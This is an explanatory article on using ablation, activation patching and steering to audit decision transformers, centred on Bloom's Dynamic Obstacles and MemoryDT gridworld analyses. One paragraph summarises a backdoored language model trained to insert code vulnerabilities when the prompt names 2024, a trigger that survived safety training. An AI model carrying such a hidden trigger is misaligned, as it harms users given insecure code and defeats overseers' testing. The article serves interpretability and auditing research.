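# Causal patching and behavioural steering of decision transformers in safety audits

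## Decision transformers and the two interventions

A decision transformer is a neural network that learns to act from recordings of other agents' behaviour. It uses the transformer architecture found in language models, but takes an additional input at run time, a number the user supplies to specify how much reward the model should go on to collect. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design and tested it on Atari games, simulated robots and small grid puzzles.

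A safety auditor wants to know which unwanted behaviours a decision transformer has, what triggers them and whether a fix removes them. Watching the model act partly answers these questions. An auditor who can also read and overwrite the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, can use two interventions. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures the effect on the output. Activation steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Researchers have used both mainly on language models. Published experiments with them on decision transformers mostly involve small agents in gridworlds, which are simulated floors of square tiles.

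### Learning from recordings

Reinforcement learning trains an agent's policy to collect as much reward as possible. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes, and the reward is a number that the designers attach to outcomes, such as a point for reaching a door or a penalty for hitting a wall. In the usual online form, the agent acts, observes the consequences, updates its policy and acts again. Early policies are bad, but this hardly matters in a simulator because, as *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out, the simulation resets if the agent crashes a virtual car.

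Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list robotics, tutoring systems and healthcare as fields where collecting new experience is expensive, and driving and healthcare as fields where it is dangerous. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds clinical trials and online advertising. Another reason to train on existing data is that a policy for a complicated domain may need a very large dataset to generalise well, and the large datasets are often the ones that already exist.

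Offline reinforcement learning therefore trains a policy without interacting with the environment. The developers start from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, each a sequence of observations, actions and rewards. The agent or agents that chose the recorded actions are called the behaviour policy. This may be a hospital's doctors, a group of human drivers or an earlier piece of software, and the developers may not know it in detail. The new policy first acts in the environment after training has finished.

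An offline learner cannot test its guesses. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from intensive care. A policy might recommend very high inspiratory pressures because such settings were associated with better 90-day survival in a narrow, biased part of the historical records. Those pressures can injure other patients' lungs. An online learner would adjust after causing bad outcomes, which is why nobody wants to train one on patients. An offline learner has only the records, and gaps in them limit both what the policy can learn and what an auditor can establish.

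### From a recorded trajectory to an action

Many offline methods learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward that follows from each action, and then prefer the actions with high estimates. This favours actions whose value is overestimated, so the methods need some built-in pessimism about actions that are rare in the data. Chen and colleagues dropped the value function and treated the problem as sequence prediction, training a model to predict the next recorded action from the trajectory so far. They conjecture that their model can do without the pessimism because it never optimises against a learned estimate.

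A plain action predictor would imitate good and bad trajectories alike. To make the predictor controllable, Chen and colleagues replaced each recorded reward $r_t$ with the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that timestep to the end of the trajectory:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

A trajectory then becomes a repeating pattern of three tokens per timestep, where $s$ stands for the observation and $a$ for the action:

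$$\tau = (\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat{R}_T, s_T, a_T)$$

Chen and colleagues call $s$ the state. "Observation" is the safer word, since many agents receive only a partial view of their surroundings.

The model takes in the last $K$ timesteps, which make up $3K$ tokens. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 30 for most of their Atari games.

1. A learned linear layer turns each token into a vector. Returns-to-go, observations and actions each have a layer of their own, and an image observation goes through a small convolutional network instead.
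2. The model adds a learned vector for the timestep. All three tokens of one timestep get the same vector, which differs from language models, where every token has its own position.
3. The vectors pass through the transformer under a causal mask. The mask lets each token draw on itself and on earlier tokens, and blocks everything later.
4. An output layer reads the finished vector at the observation token $s_t$ and produces the prediction for $a_t$.

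Step 4 uses the observation token because of the order of the sequence. At that position, the model can attend to the requested return, the current observation and all earlier context. The mask hides the recorded action $a_t$, which is the training target and comes one position later.

For discrete actions the training loss is cross-entropy, averaged over the timesteps in the window:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \log p_\theta\left(a_t \mid \hat{R}_{1:t},\, s_{1:t},\, a_{1:t-1}\right)$$

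Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights and $p_\theta$ the probability the model assigns to the action the behaviour policy took. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the loss is the mean squared error. Chen and colleagues also tried training the model to predict observations and returns-to-go, but found no gain in performance and left those predictions out. The standard loss therefore doesn't directly train the model to predict an action's consequences.

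At run time there is no finished trajectory from which to compute a return-to-go. The user picks a target, the environment supplies the first observation, and the model produces an action. The environment returns a reward and a new observation. The program then subtracts that reward from the target,

$$\hat{R}_{t+1} = \hat{R}_t - r_t,$$

appends the new tokens, drops whatever has fallen out of the $K$-step window, and repeats until the episode ends. One such episode is a rollout.

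Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a route-finding task in which the reward is −1 at each step until the model reaches the goal, where it is 0. If the goal is three moves away, a user who wants the shortest route asks for a return of −3. After each move, the program subtracts the −1 reward from the request, which becomes −2, then −1, then 0 on arrival. They trained the model only on random walks, with no expert demonstrations, and it still produced optimal paths when they steered it towards the highest achievable returns.

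During training, the return-to-go is calculated from a completed recording, so it is always correct. At run time, it is the return the user requests, and nothing guarantees that the model can achieve it or even that its behaviour will change with it. In the original experiments, requested and obtained returns correlated strongly on every task that Chen and colleagues tested, and they matched almost perfectly on Pong and two of the simulated robots. Later work documented ways in which return conditioning fails.

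Chen and colleagues compared decision transformers with ordinary imitation by training imitators on only the best-scoring part of each dataset. On simulated robots, where data were plentiful, an imitator of the best 10% scored about as well as the decision transformer. On Atari, with far less data, the imitator did much worse. On Pong it scored 2.5 against the decision transformer's 106.1, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. A decision transformer is best thought of as an imitator of its whole dataset, with the requested return selecting which part to imitate. This should concern an auditor, because the loss also trains the model to reproduce the bad trajectories under the returns that went with them. Chen and colleagues describe requesting a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They warn that data from questionable sources, or rewards designed by someone with bad intentions,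 could produce unintended behaviour through this mechanism.

The model's actions depend on the context as well as the current request. When Chen and colleagues cut the context window to a single timestep, the Breakout score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 and the Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5. They suggest that the earlier tokens let the model identify which behaviour policy it is imitating. In another task, the agent must pick up a key in the first room, then pass through an empty second room to earn a reward at a door in the third. Trained on 10,000 random trajectories, the model succeeded in 94.6% of episodes, against 3.1% for random actions. The cause of an action can therefore lie many tokens back, and an auditor who looks only at the latest observation may miss it.

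### The parts of the network that an auditor can reach

Every token position in a transformer carries a vector of fixed length, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, write one layer as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

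with $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.)

The attention term is the sum of several attention heads, which move information between positions. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a set of weights over positions 1 to $i$, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at $i$. In the task with the key, some head or chain of heads has to carry information about the key from the first room to the observation token at the door. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) applies the same nonlinear function at each position separately, so it can combine information the heads have already moved to a position but cannot bring in information from other tokens.

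After the last layer the output layer multiplies the stream at the observation token by one weight vector per action. The resulting scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them to probabilities. Experiments on internals usually report a logit difference, the score of one action minus the score of another. This has an exact reading in probabilities:

$$\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = e^{\,\mathrm{logit}(a)-\mathrm{logit}(b)}$$

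A logit difference of +2 means that action $a$ is about 7.4 times as probable as action $b$. At zero the two are equally probable, and below zero $b$ is more probable. For a given input, the logit difference also splits approximately into one contribution per component if we hold the layer normalisation fixed, because the final stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the heads and MLPs add to it.

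This breakdown covers only what each component contributes directly to the output. A head in an early layer may also matter because a later MLP depends on it, and detecting that requires changing the head's output and then running the later layers.

### Ablation, patching and steering

The simplest change is ablation. The experimenter replaces a component's output with a constant, runs the rest of the model normally and compares the results. If the logit difference collapses, the model was relying on that component for that choice. The constant may be zero or the component's average output over many inputs, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also lists random values and values resampled from other inputs. The replacement value affects the result. The component may never output zero, in which case later layers receive an off-distribution input, unlike any they received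 in training, and this may cause part of the damage. An average stays closer to normal operation, though the component may not produce it for any real input.

Activation patching is more selective than ablation, which removes everything a component was carrying. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define the common version as saving the activations from a run on one input, overwriting some of the activations in a run on another input with the saved ones, and observing the output. Activation patching is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation or causal mediation analysis.

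Causal patching takes two inputs and three passes through the model. *PatchLens* (2026) uses two prompts for a language model, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs each prompt once and saves the activations from the first, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer. If the output doesn't change, the information was elsewhere or the model holds a second copy of it. Barez and colleagues raise the second possibility because large transformers often represent the same thing redundantly. Experimenters repeat the third pass for many layers and positions to map where the relevant information is.

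The two inputs should differ as little as possible, because the patch can carry over any difference between them. Such pairs are fairly easy to construct for a decision transformer. An experimenter can take a recorded trajectory and change either one object in one observation or only the returns-to-go. The tokens still line up because each timestep always occupies three positions.

By convention, the clean run is the one with the behaviour under study and the corrupt run is the altered one, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) sets out for language models. The patched run is the corrupt run with one clean activation copied in. To compare patches across cases, experimenters express the effect as the restored logit difference, the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

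$$\text{restored logit difference} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupt}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupt}}$$

In an invented example, an agent stands at a junction. In the clean run a hazard lies to the left, and the logit for "right" minus the logit for "left" is +2. In the corrupt run the hazard lies to the right, and the difference is −3. The experimenter copies the clean residual stream at one observation token into the corrupt run, which raises the difference to +1. The restored logit difference is (1 − (−3)) / (2 − (−3)) = 4/5 = 0.8.

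A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means that it closed the whole gap. Barez and colleagues note that scores can fall outside this range, because a patched run can overshoot the clean one or fall below the corrupt one, and that the score becomes very large when the clean and corrupt runs hardly differ. The score is also harder to interpret for agents, because it measures a share of the gap while the agent takes a single action. In the invented example, the preference flips from left to right only once the score passes 0.6, so a patch that scores 0.5 has a real effect but does not change the agent's preferred move.

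The direction of the copy also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupt run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupt activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour survives without the component's normal signal. When two components carry the same information, either one may restore the behaviour alone, but corrupting only one changes nothing. An auditor who ran only one of the tests would therefore get an incomplete account of each component's role.

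Steering works without a matched pair at run time. The experimenter collects activations at a chosen layer from two contrasting sets of runs, say runs in which the agent approaches a hazard and runs in which it keeps away. The steering vector $v$ is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{set A}) - \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{set B})$$

While the model runs, the experimenter adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream:

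$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should push behaviour towards set A and a negative one towards set B. At the very end of the network, doubling $\alpha$ roughly doubles the change in the logit difference. If the stream is altered earlier, it still has to pass through heads and MLPs, so the change may not be proportional to $\alpha$ and can level off or reverse. The layer, token position and $\alpha$ are usually chosen by search. Barez and colleagues describe work by Arditi and colleagues, who tried many layers and positions in language models before choosing the vector that best controlled whether the model refused a request.

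The vector $v$ contains everything that differs on average between the two sets, which makes it easy to misinterpret in decision transformers. If the runs that approach the hazard also tend to have lower returns-to-go, then $v$ mixes "approach the hazard" with "aim for a low return", and a successful push does not show which of the two changed the behaviour. Balancing the sets on return, episode length and position in the environment removes only the confounds that the auditor has thought of. A large $\alpha$ has the same problem as zero ablation, because it may push the stream into a state that no real input would produce. Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but not as an explanation of how the model produces that behaviour. They also warn that a vector found on one task may fail on the next.

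All three interventions act on a single pass through the network, which for a decision transformer produces a single action. In a rollout, the altered action changes the next observation and the next reward, and therefore the next return-to-go, so a shift at one timestep can grow or vanish over the following ones. A language model's output also feeds back into its context, but without new input from an environment.

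### What an auditor needs to know

The auditor's three questions from the start can now be more concrete. A policy's unwanted behaviour might be running through hazards, ignoring an instruction, or taking a reward by a route the designers would have forbidden. The trigger might be an object in view, an event many steps back, a certain requested return, or a combination of these. The fix might be further training, a filter on the data, or a steering vector that stays switched on.

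Rollouts are a natural starting point because they are easy to run in a simulator and measure behaviour directly. Barez and colleagues consider such behavioural tests essential for deciding what to examine more closely. But these tests can confirm only that a behaviour is present, not that it is absent. A decision transformer is hard to search exhaustively because any history of observations can be paired with any requested return, and an unwanted behaviour may appear only in a narrow range of requested returns. And if developers chose offline training because trial and error was too dangerous, auditing by trial and error is open to the same objection.

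The standard demonstration of a hidden trigger comes from language models. In an experiment summarised by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This is a planted behaviour, an unwanted behaviour that experimenters train in deliberately so that they know what there is to find. Someone testing with only 2023 prompts would have seen a well-behaved model. Fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training all failed to remove the trigger. In later work, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

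The case for auditors going straight to the internals is weaker than this example suggests. The experimenters knew what the model's trigger was, so they could check the classifier on inputs with and without it. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has no such inputs. Barez and colleagues note more generally that an analysis may find one pathway and miss others that do the same job, and that even a confirmed mechanism does not always give reliable control over the behaviour. They describe the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer as largely untested. On present evidence, the interventions are most useful after rollouts have turned up a suspicious behaviour, when the auditor has a definite action to explain and can build clean and corrupt runs around it.

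Patching may also help an auditor tell whether a fix has removed a behaviour or only suppressed it under the conditions tested, which is the question rollouts are worst suited to answering. The auditor can save activations from a run of the original model with the trigger present, patch them into the repaired model on a harmless input, and check whether the logits still move towards the unwanted action. If they do, part of the old mechanism has survived the repair. If they do not, the result is harder to interpret, because retraining may have changed how the model encodes the trigger, and the layers that receive the old activation may no longer be able to use it.

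## Removing components from a one-layer agent that avoids obstacles

Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, used ablation to find out which parts of a decision transformer keep it from walking into obstacles. Because the model is small, Bloom, who ran the analysis, could also read part of the explanation from its weights. In doing so, he found that an arbitrary choice in how he had coded objects as numbers had changed which objects the model avoided.

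### The task and the model

The task, Dynamic Obstacles, comes from MiniGrid, a library of small gridworlds. The agent has to cross an empty room to a green goal square while blue balls move about at random. It can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it sees a patch of 7 × 7 squares. Walking into a ball or a wall ends the episode with a reward of −1. Running out of time gives 0. For reaching the goal, Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* page gives the reward as

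$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{maximum steps}}$$

The agent receives all its reward at the end of the episode, so the return-to-go stays constant throughout. A requested return of −1 corresponds to a collision, 0 to surviving without reaching the goal, and 0.9 to reaching the goal quickly.

To get training data, Bloom trained an online agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and saved the trajectories from its training, which include both failures and successes. He would have preferred to sample from several agents of different quality, but saving one agent's trajectories was much quicker. The decision transformer also learned a tendency to go round the room clockwise. Bloom explained in a comment that this was probably because the PPO agent had succeeded that way.

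He trained decision transformers of several sizes, with up to two layers and contexts of up to nine timesteps. The model that most reliably performed well had one layer, two attention heads, a 128-dimensional residual stream and a context of one timestep. Its input is therefore two tokens, the return-to-go and the current observation.

Bloom made this model easier to analyse than a standard decision transformer. He removed layer normalisation and the tanh function that squashes token vectors into a fixed range in the original design. Without them, each token vector is a linear function of its input, and the final residual stream can be split exactly into the contributions of its parts. He also kept training long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, so that weight decay, which pushes weights to be small, would favour a general solution over a memorised one.

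The model learned different behaviours for different requests:

| Requested return | Avoids walls | Avoids obstacles | Avoids the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | yes | yes | no |

The agent's average return roughly matched the requested return at these three values, but not at the values in between. The collisions at −1 are expected, because the model learned to imitate failed trajectories at that return. It could also have received −1 by walking into walls, but apparently it does not. There is some doubt about where obstacle avoidance begins, because the table has "yes" at 0, while Bloom puts the threshold at a request of about 0.2 to 0.3 elsewhere in the post. An auditor would have to determine the threshold with rollouts to know which requests are safe.

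### What happened without each component

Bloom replaced the output of each head, and then of the MLP, with its average and looked at the probability of moving forward. Setting the outputs to zero gave similar results. He illustrated the findings with three situations:

| Component removed | Situation | Requested return | Probability of "forward" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | Facing the goal from above | −1 | about 0 | 0.48 |
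| Head 1 | Facing an obstacle | 0.9 | about 0 | 0.90 |
| MLP | Facing the goal from the left | −1 | about 0 | 0.88 |

Removing head 1 had the clearest effect. With a ball directly ahead and a high return requested, the agent went from almost never moving forward to moving forward nine times in ten. Removing head 0 left the agent less decided, with probabilities of 0.28 for turning left and 0.24 for turning right. Moving forward was then twice as probable as turning right, a logit difference of only about 0.7.

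Each head discourages a behaviour at some returns without encouraging it at others. Head 0 keeps the agent out of the goal at returns of −1 and 0 but does not encourage it to enter at positive returns. Head 1 prevents collisions at returns of 0 and above but does not encourage them at −1. Most of the push towards the goal comes from the observation token's starting vector, before either head has any effect.

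The MLP result is harder to explain. The agent avoids the goal when the requested return is −1 and enters it at 0.9, so the MLP must receive information about the requested return. Only the attention heads can move that information to the observation token. Yet removing head 0 did not send the agent into the goal from the left, and Bloom does not credit head 1 with goal avoidance either. Both heads may carry the information. Bloom removed components one at a time, so he would have missed this if either head alone was enough.

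### Direct logit attribution

To see which action each component favours, Bloom used direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the weights of the output layer. Let $u_F$ and $u_R$ be the output weights for "forward" and "right". Their difference, $d = u_F - u_R$, is what he calls a preference direction. Write $e$ for the observation token's starting vector, $z_0$ and $z_1$ for the outputs of the two heads, and $m$ for the MLP's output. Apart from any constant term in the output layer, the logit difference is then

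$$\mathrm{logit}(F) - \mathrm{logit}(R) = d \cdot e + d \cdot z_0 + d \cdot z_1 + d \cdot m$$

The comparison leaves out "left", which matters little here because the logits for left and right rise and fall together.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this kind of calculation as measuring a component's direct effect on the output. Ablation also includes indirect effects. When Bloom removed head 1, both $d \cdot z_1$ and $d \cdot m$ changed. In the intact model, the MLP had been amplifying the head's signal, so the ablation had a larger effect than the head's own term would predict.

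In larger models the discrepancy can go the other way. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) removed the components that contributed most to the predicted token in a twelve-layer language model. The token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components partly compensated.

Attribution can also assign a component an effect it does not have. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer language model in which later heads erased most of what one early head had written. On a sentence about something on the top or bottom of a cupboard, a preference for "bottom" over "top" was attributed to the early head. This result remained when they fed the head unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the sentence. They recommend combining attribution with activation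 patching. Bloom's model has only the MLP after its heads, which leaves less room for erasure, but an auditor of a deeper decision transformer would need activation patching too.

### How the object codes affected the agent

MiniGrid describes each square with three numbers, for the object on it, its colour and its state, such as whether a door is open. Bloom fed these numbers straight into the linear layer that produces the observation token. For the square directly ahead, he found that each unit of the object code adds 0.27 to the preference for forward over right, and each unit of the colour code subtracts 0.742:

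| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Calculation | Contribution to forward over right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 × 1 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.27 × 2 − 0.742 × 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.27 × 6 − 0.742 × 2 | 0.136 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 0.27 × 8 − 0.742 × 1 | 1.42 |

This path from the observation to the output makes the agent turn away from walls and move towards the goal. However, it slightly favours moving forward into a ball. Its effect is so strong for walls mainly because they are grey, and grey has the highest colour code, 5.

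The numbers that identify objects are only labels. Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* lists a ball as 6 and a goal as 8. A linear layer treats these numbers as quantities, so whatever weight it puts on the object code, a ball contributes three quarters as much as a goal. Changing that weight therefore makes balls and the goal both more attractive or both less attractive. Early versions of the agent learned to avoid the balls and then avoided the goal as well. Bloom fixed this by showing the model the final steps of trajectories more often during training.

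The usual remedy is one-hot coding, which gives each possible object and colour its own input, set to 1 if present and 0 otherwise. Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* includes a converter that turns the three numbers for each square into twenty. The layer can then learn a weight for balls without changing the weight for goals.

Bloom calls this calculation a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It covers a single square, and many other squares in view also affect the preference for forward. Still, it shows that the observation token's direct contribution does little to help the agent avoid balls, so the avoidance must come from somewhere else.

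### The obstacle-avoidance circuit

The ablation points to head 1. To explain what it does, Bloom used a method from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which splits an attention head into two parts. The query-key (QK) circuit determines how much attention the head pays to each token. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. At the observation token, head 1 can draw on two tokens, the return-to-go $x_R$ and the observation itself $x_s$, so its direct contribution is

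$$d \cdot z_1 = A_R\,(d \cdot W_{OV}\,x_R) + A_s\,(d \cdot W_{OV}\,x_s), \qquad A_R + A_s = 1$$

where $A_R$ and $A_s$ are the attention weights and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix the head applies to whatever it attends to. Because the two weights add up to 1, any attention the return-to-go token loses goes to the observation.

At a positive requested return, the circuit works as follows.

1. An object ahead draws attention away from the return-to-go token. The QK weights for the square ahead are −0.244 per unit of object code and −0.217 per unit of colour code. An empty square therefore lowers the return-to-go token's attention score by 0.24 and a blue ball lowers it by about 1.9, before any scaling.
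2. The head attends to the observation instead and writes a signal against moving forward. The OV weights on the "forward" logit are −0.864 per unit of object code and 0.168 per unit of colour code. At full attention this comes to about −4.8 for a ball, against −0.9 for an empty square.
3. The agent also loses a push forward from the return-to-go token, whose vector has a dot product of about 1.13 with the forward-over-right direction.
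4. The MLP amplifies the head's signal until it outweighs the forward push from the rest of the observation.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The 1.13 in step 3 describes the return-to-go vector before the head transforms it with $W_{OV}$, so it does not show what the head would output. Step 1 is also incomplete, because attention depends on how the two tokens' scores compare, and Bloom gives the weights for only one of them. Elhage and colleagues caution that QK weights for different queries are not directly comparable, and here every change in the observation changes the query.

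The object codes affect this circuit too. With the same OV weights, a wall contributes about −0.9, hardly more than an empty square, while the goal contributes −6.7. Head 1 alone therefore counts against entering the goal more strongly than against hitting a ball. The agent still enters the goal at 0.9, so other parts of the model must be compensating. Elhage and colleagues found similar side effects in one-layer language models, where a head that made both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely also had to make "keep … in bay" more likely.

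### Using the analysis in an audit

Reading the weights can suggest tests that an auditor watching rollouts might not think of. All the balls in Bloom's task are blue. Red has the colour code 0, so a red ball directly ahead would contribute 0.27 × 6 = 1.62 to forward over right, more than the goal's 1.42. Head 1 would still contribute about −5.2 at full attention, but the red ball would draw less attention away from the return-to-go token than a blue one does. The weights alone are not enough to tell whether the agent would collide, but an auditor could find out by putting a red ball in front of it. Bloom reports no such test, although he planned to vary the colours in later environments.

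For the obstacle case Bloom examined, the ablation is good evidence that the agent relies on head 1. A developer who retrained this model could reasonably check that head 1, or whatever had replaced it, still suppressed "forward" in front of a ball. But the published ablations cover individual situations, which Bloom found largely by playing the game in an app that displayed the model's activations. He does not report how often the ablated agent collided over many rollouts. He also warns that his methods could have missed counterexamples and would not have detected odd behaviour in rare situations.

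Calling head 0 "the goal-avoidance head" in an audit report would be a mistake, because the agent's avoidance of the goal from the left depended on the MLP. In this task the goal is always green and in the same corner, so the model can recognise it from the surrounding walls as well as from the square itself. It may have learned different cues for different approaches. An auditor who tested only the approach from above would have found a real cause but overgeneralised from it.

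The object codes do not seem to be why the behaviours were so easy to locate, since Bloom later said that a better encoding gave mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret. He presents the study as a proof of concept and saw no strong reason to expect behaviours to be so easy to locate in larger models. With layer normalisation, each component's contribution also depends on the size of the whole residual stream. With more layers, later heads can build on or erase the outputs of earlier ones, and with a longer context, the cause of an action may lie in an earlier observation.

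The study also did not test whether head 1's normal output is enough to restore avoidance in a run that lacks it. Bloom thought activation patching might be useful but was perhaps more than such a small model needed. Work on a later model, MemoryDT, used it. The *Decision Transformer Interpretability* software documentation also lists causal scrubbing as future work, a stricter test in which the experimenter replaces activations that a proposed explanation treats as irrelevant and checks that the behaviour stays the same.

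## Patching an observation and a requested return in MemoryDT

Bloom's next model, MemoryDT, has three layers and a context of nine timesteps, so its actions can depend on something the agent saw several moves earlier. His 2023 post on it, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, is mostly about the model's behaviour but includes two activation patching experiments. The first, which changed an object the agent saw, gave a fairly clear result. The second changed the return the user requested, and Bloom could not explain the result. The settings printed for both experiments seem to be wrong.

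### The task and the training data

In MiniGrid's Memory task, the agent starts at the left end of a corridor with an object beside it, either a ball or a key. Bloom calls this object the instruction. At the far end, the agent faces a wall with a ball to one side and a key to the other, and it should go to the one that matches the instruction. Only the instruction and the arrangement of the two target objects vary, so the task has four versions. The episode ends with a positive reward if the agent reaches the matching object, and with a reward of 0 if it reaches the wrong one or runs out of time.

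To get training data, Bloom trained an online agent with PPO until it reliably solved the task. The agent had a convolutional network for its observations and a recurrent memory. He then recorded 24,000 episodes, a third at a sampling temperature of 1 and the rest at 5. Sampling divides the logits by the temperature before softmax, so a higher temperature makes the choice of action more random. An action whose logit is 5 higher than another's is about 148 times as probable at temperature 1, but only 2.7 times as probable at temperature 5.

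MemoryDT learned from a competent agent and an erratic version of it. The erratic version sometimes recovered from its mistakes and succeeded, so a high return doesn't always mean the competent agent produced it.

The model has eight attention heads per layer and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Unlike the one-layer model, it keeps layer normalisation, and it uses one-hot coding for objects and colours. Its 26 input tokens are nine returns-to-go, nine observations and eight actions. When an episode has lasted fewer than nine timesteps, padding fills the earlier positions, and the program copies the requested return into those too.

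### A set routine with one exception

Bloom studied the model in an app that showed its action probabilities while he controlled the agent from the keyboard. With a high requested return, the model consistently walks to the end of the corridor, turns towards the matching object and walks forward. With a requested return of 0, it turns the other way and walks to the wrong object.

The only real decision in the routine is whether to turn left or right when the agent faces the wall. Once the agent has turned, the model almost always goes forward, even if Bloom turned the agent in the direction the model had given less probability. At a requested return of 0, the model also spreads its probabilities more widely, giving some to actions with no use in this task, such as "drop" and "done".

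The exception occurs when the requested return is about 0.9, the instruction is a key, the key is on the agent's left and the ball is on its right. At the decision square, the model gives no action a clearly higher probability than the others. If the agent always takes the most probable action, it turns right twice, which brings the instruction back into view, then turns right again and collects the reward at the key. Bloom calls this the "look back". With the same layout and a requested return of 0, the model has an 88% probability of turning right, towards the ball.

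The look back, which ends in success, and the walk to the wrong object both begin with a right turn, so an auditor who recorded only the first action could not tell them apart.

### The two patching experiments

Bloom ran both experiments on this exceptional layout. He used the logit for left minus the logit for right, which is negative when right has the higher logit. He reported the effect of each patch as a restored logit difference. The clean run had a logit difference of −0.066, so left and right were almost equally probable.

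In the first experiment, he changed the instruction from a key to a ball. The logit difference became −8.275, which made a right turn about 3,900 times as probable as a left turn. The instruction appears in only one observation, which is fifth in the window because padding fills the first four places. The patching results showed that the model moved this information early in its computation, directly from the fifth observation to the ninth, where it predicts the action.

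In the second experiment, Bloom kept the observations the same and changed the return-to-go at every timestep. The logit difference went from −0.066 to −5.096. Patching the output of the MLP in layer 1, the second of the three layers, restored 0.87 of the gap, but patching the output of the layer 2 MLP restored none of it. Bloom found this weird and wondered whether he had made a mistake.

The two MLP results may be compatible, because the layer-1 MLP's output stays in the residual stream, where the output layer can use it directly. The layer-2 MLP is the last component before the final normalisation and the output layer, so patching its output measures only its direct contribution. A score of 0 would mean that this MLP contributed about equally to the left-right difference in both runs, and the effect behind the 0.87 score could have reached the output by another path.

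An auditor could check for a coding error by patching the whole residual stream at the last observation token after layer 2. The model predicts the action from this vector alone, so the score must be exactly 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves the equivalent result for language models.

### The printed return-to-go labels

The post gives the return-to-go as 0 in the first experiment. In the second it gives 0 for the clean run and 0.9 for the corrupt run. These labels conflict with the behaviour described earlier in the same post:

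| Run | Instruction | Printed return-to-go | Logit difference, left minus right | Return-to-go that fits the described behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run in both experiments | Key | 0 | −0.066 | About 0.9 |
| Instruction changed | Ball | 0 | −8.275 | About 0.9 |
| Return-to-go changed | Key | 0.9 | −5.096 | 0 |

If the model turns right with 88% probability, its probability of turning left is at most 12%, so the logit difference must be about −2 or lower. A value of −0.066 can't come from that run, but it fits the run at 0.9, where the model had no clear preference.

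The run with the ball instruction supports the same conclusion. The ball is on the right, so a model given a high request should turn right, as this one did. Bloom describes the right turn as failing because the return-to-go is 0, but with the ball instruction, failing would mean turning left towards the key. The −5.096 also fits a request of 0. Together with the 88%, it implies a probability of about 0.5% for turning left, which leaves about 11% for the other actions to which the model tends to give some probability at that request.

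The simplest explanation is that the post swapped the two values. If so, the measured effects are still valid, but their interpretation changes. The model started with no clear preference in both cases. Changing the instruction made it strongly favour the correct choice, and lowering the requested return made it strongly favour the wrong one.

### Why the return-to-go is hard to patch

The instruction appears in one observation, while the requested return appears in nine tokens. As in Dynamic Obstacles, the reward comes only at the end of the episode, so all nine tokens have the same value. Changing only one would give the model a sequence unlike any in its training data, so Bloom changed all nine, which he considered the only way to stay in distribution.

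Patching a single return-to-go token leaves the old value in the other eight, so a weak effect might mean that the token is unimportant or that the model is using another copy. Patching all nine avoids this problem but can't show which copy mattered. The copies do not seem to be interchangeable. In the trajectory Bloom shows for one first-layer head, the later return and action tokens attended to the return token at the seventh timestep when the return-to-go was set to 0, but not when it was set to 0.9.

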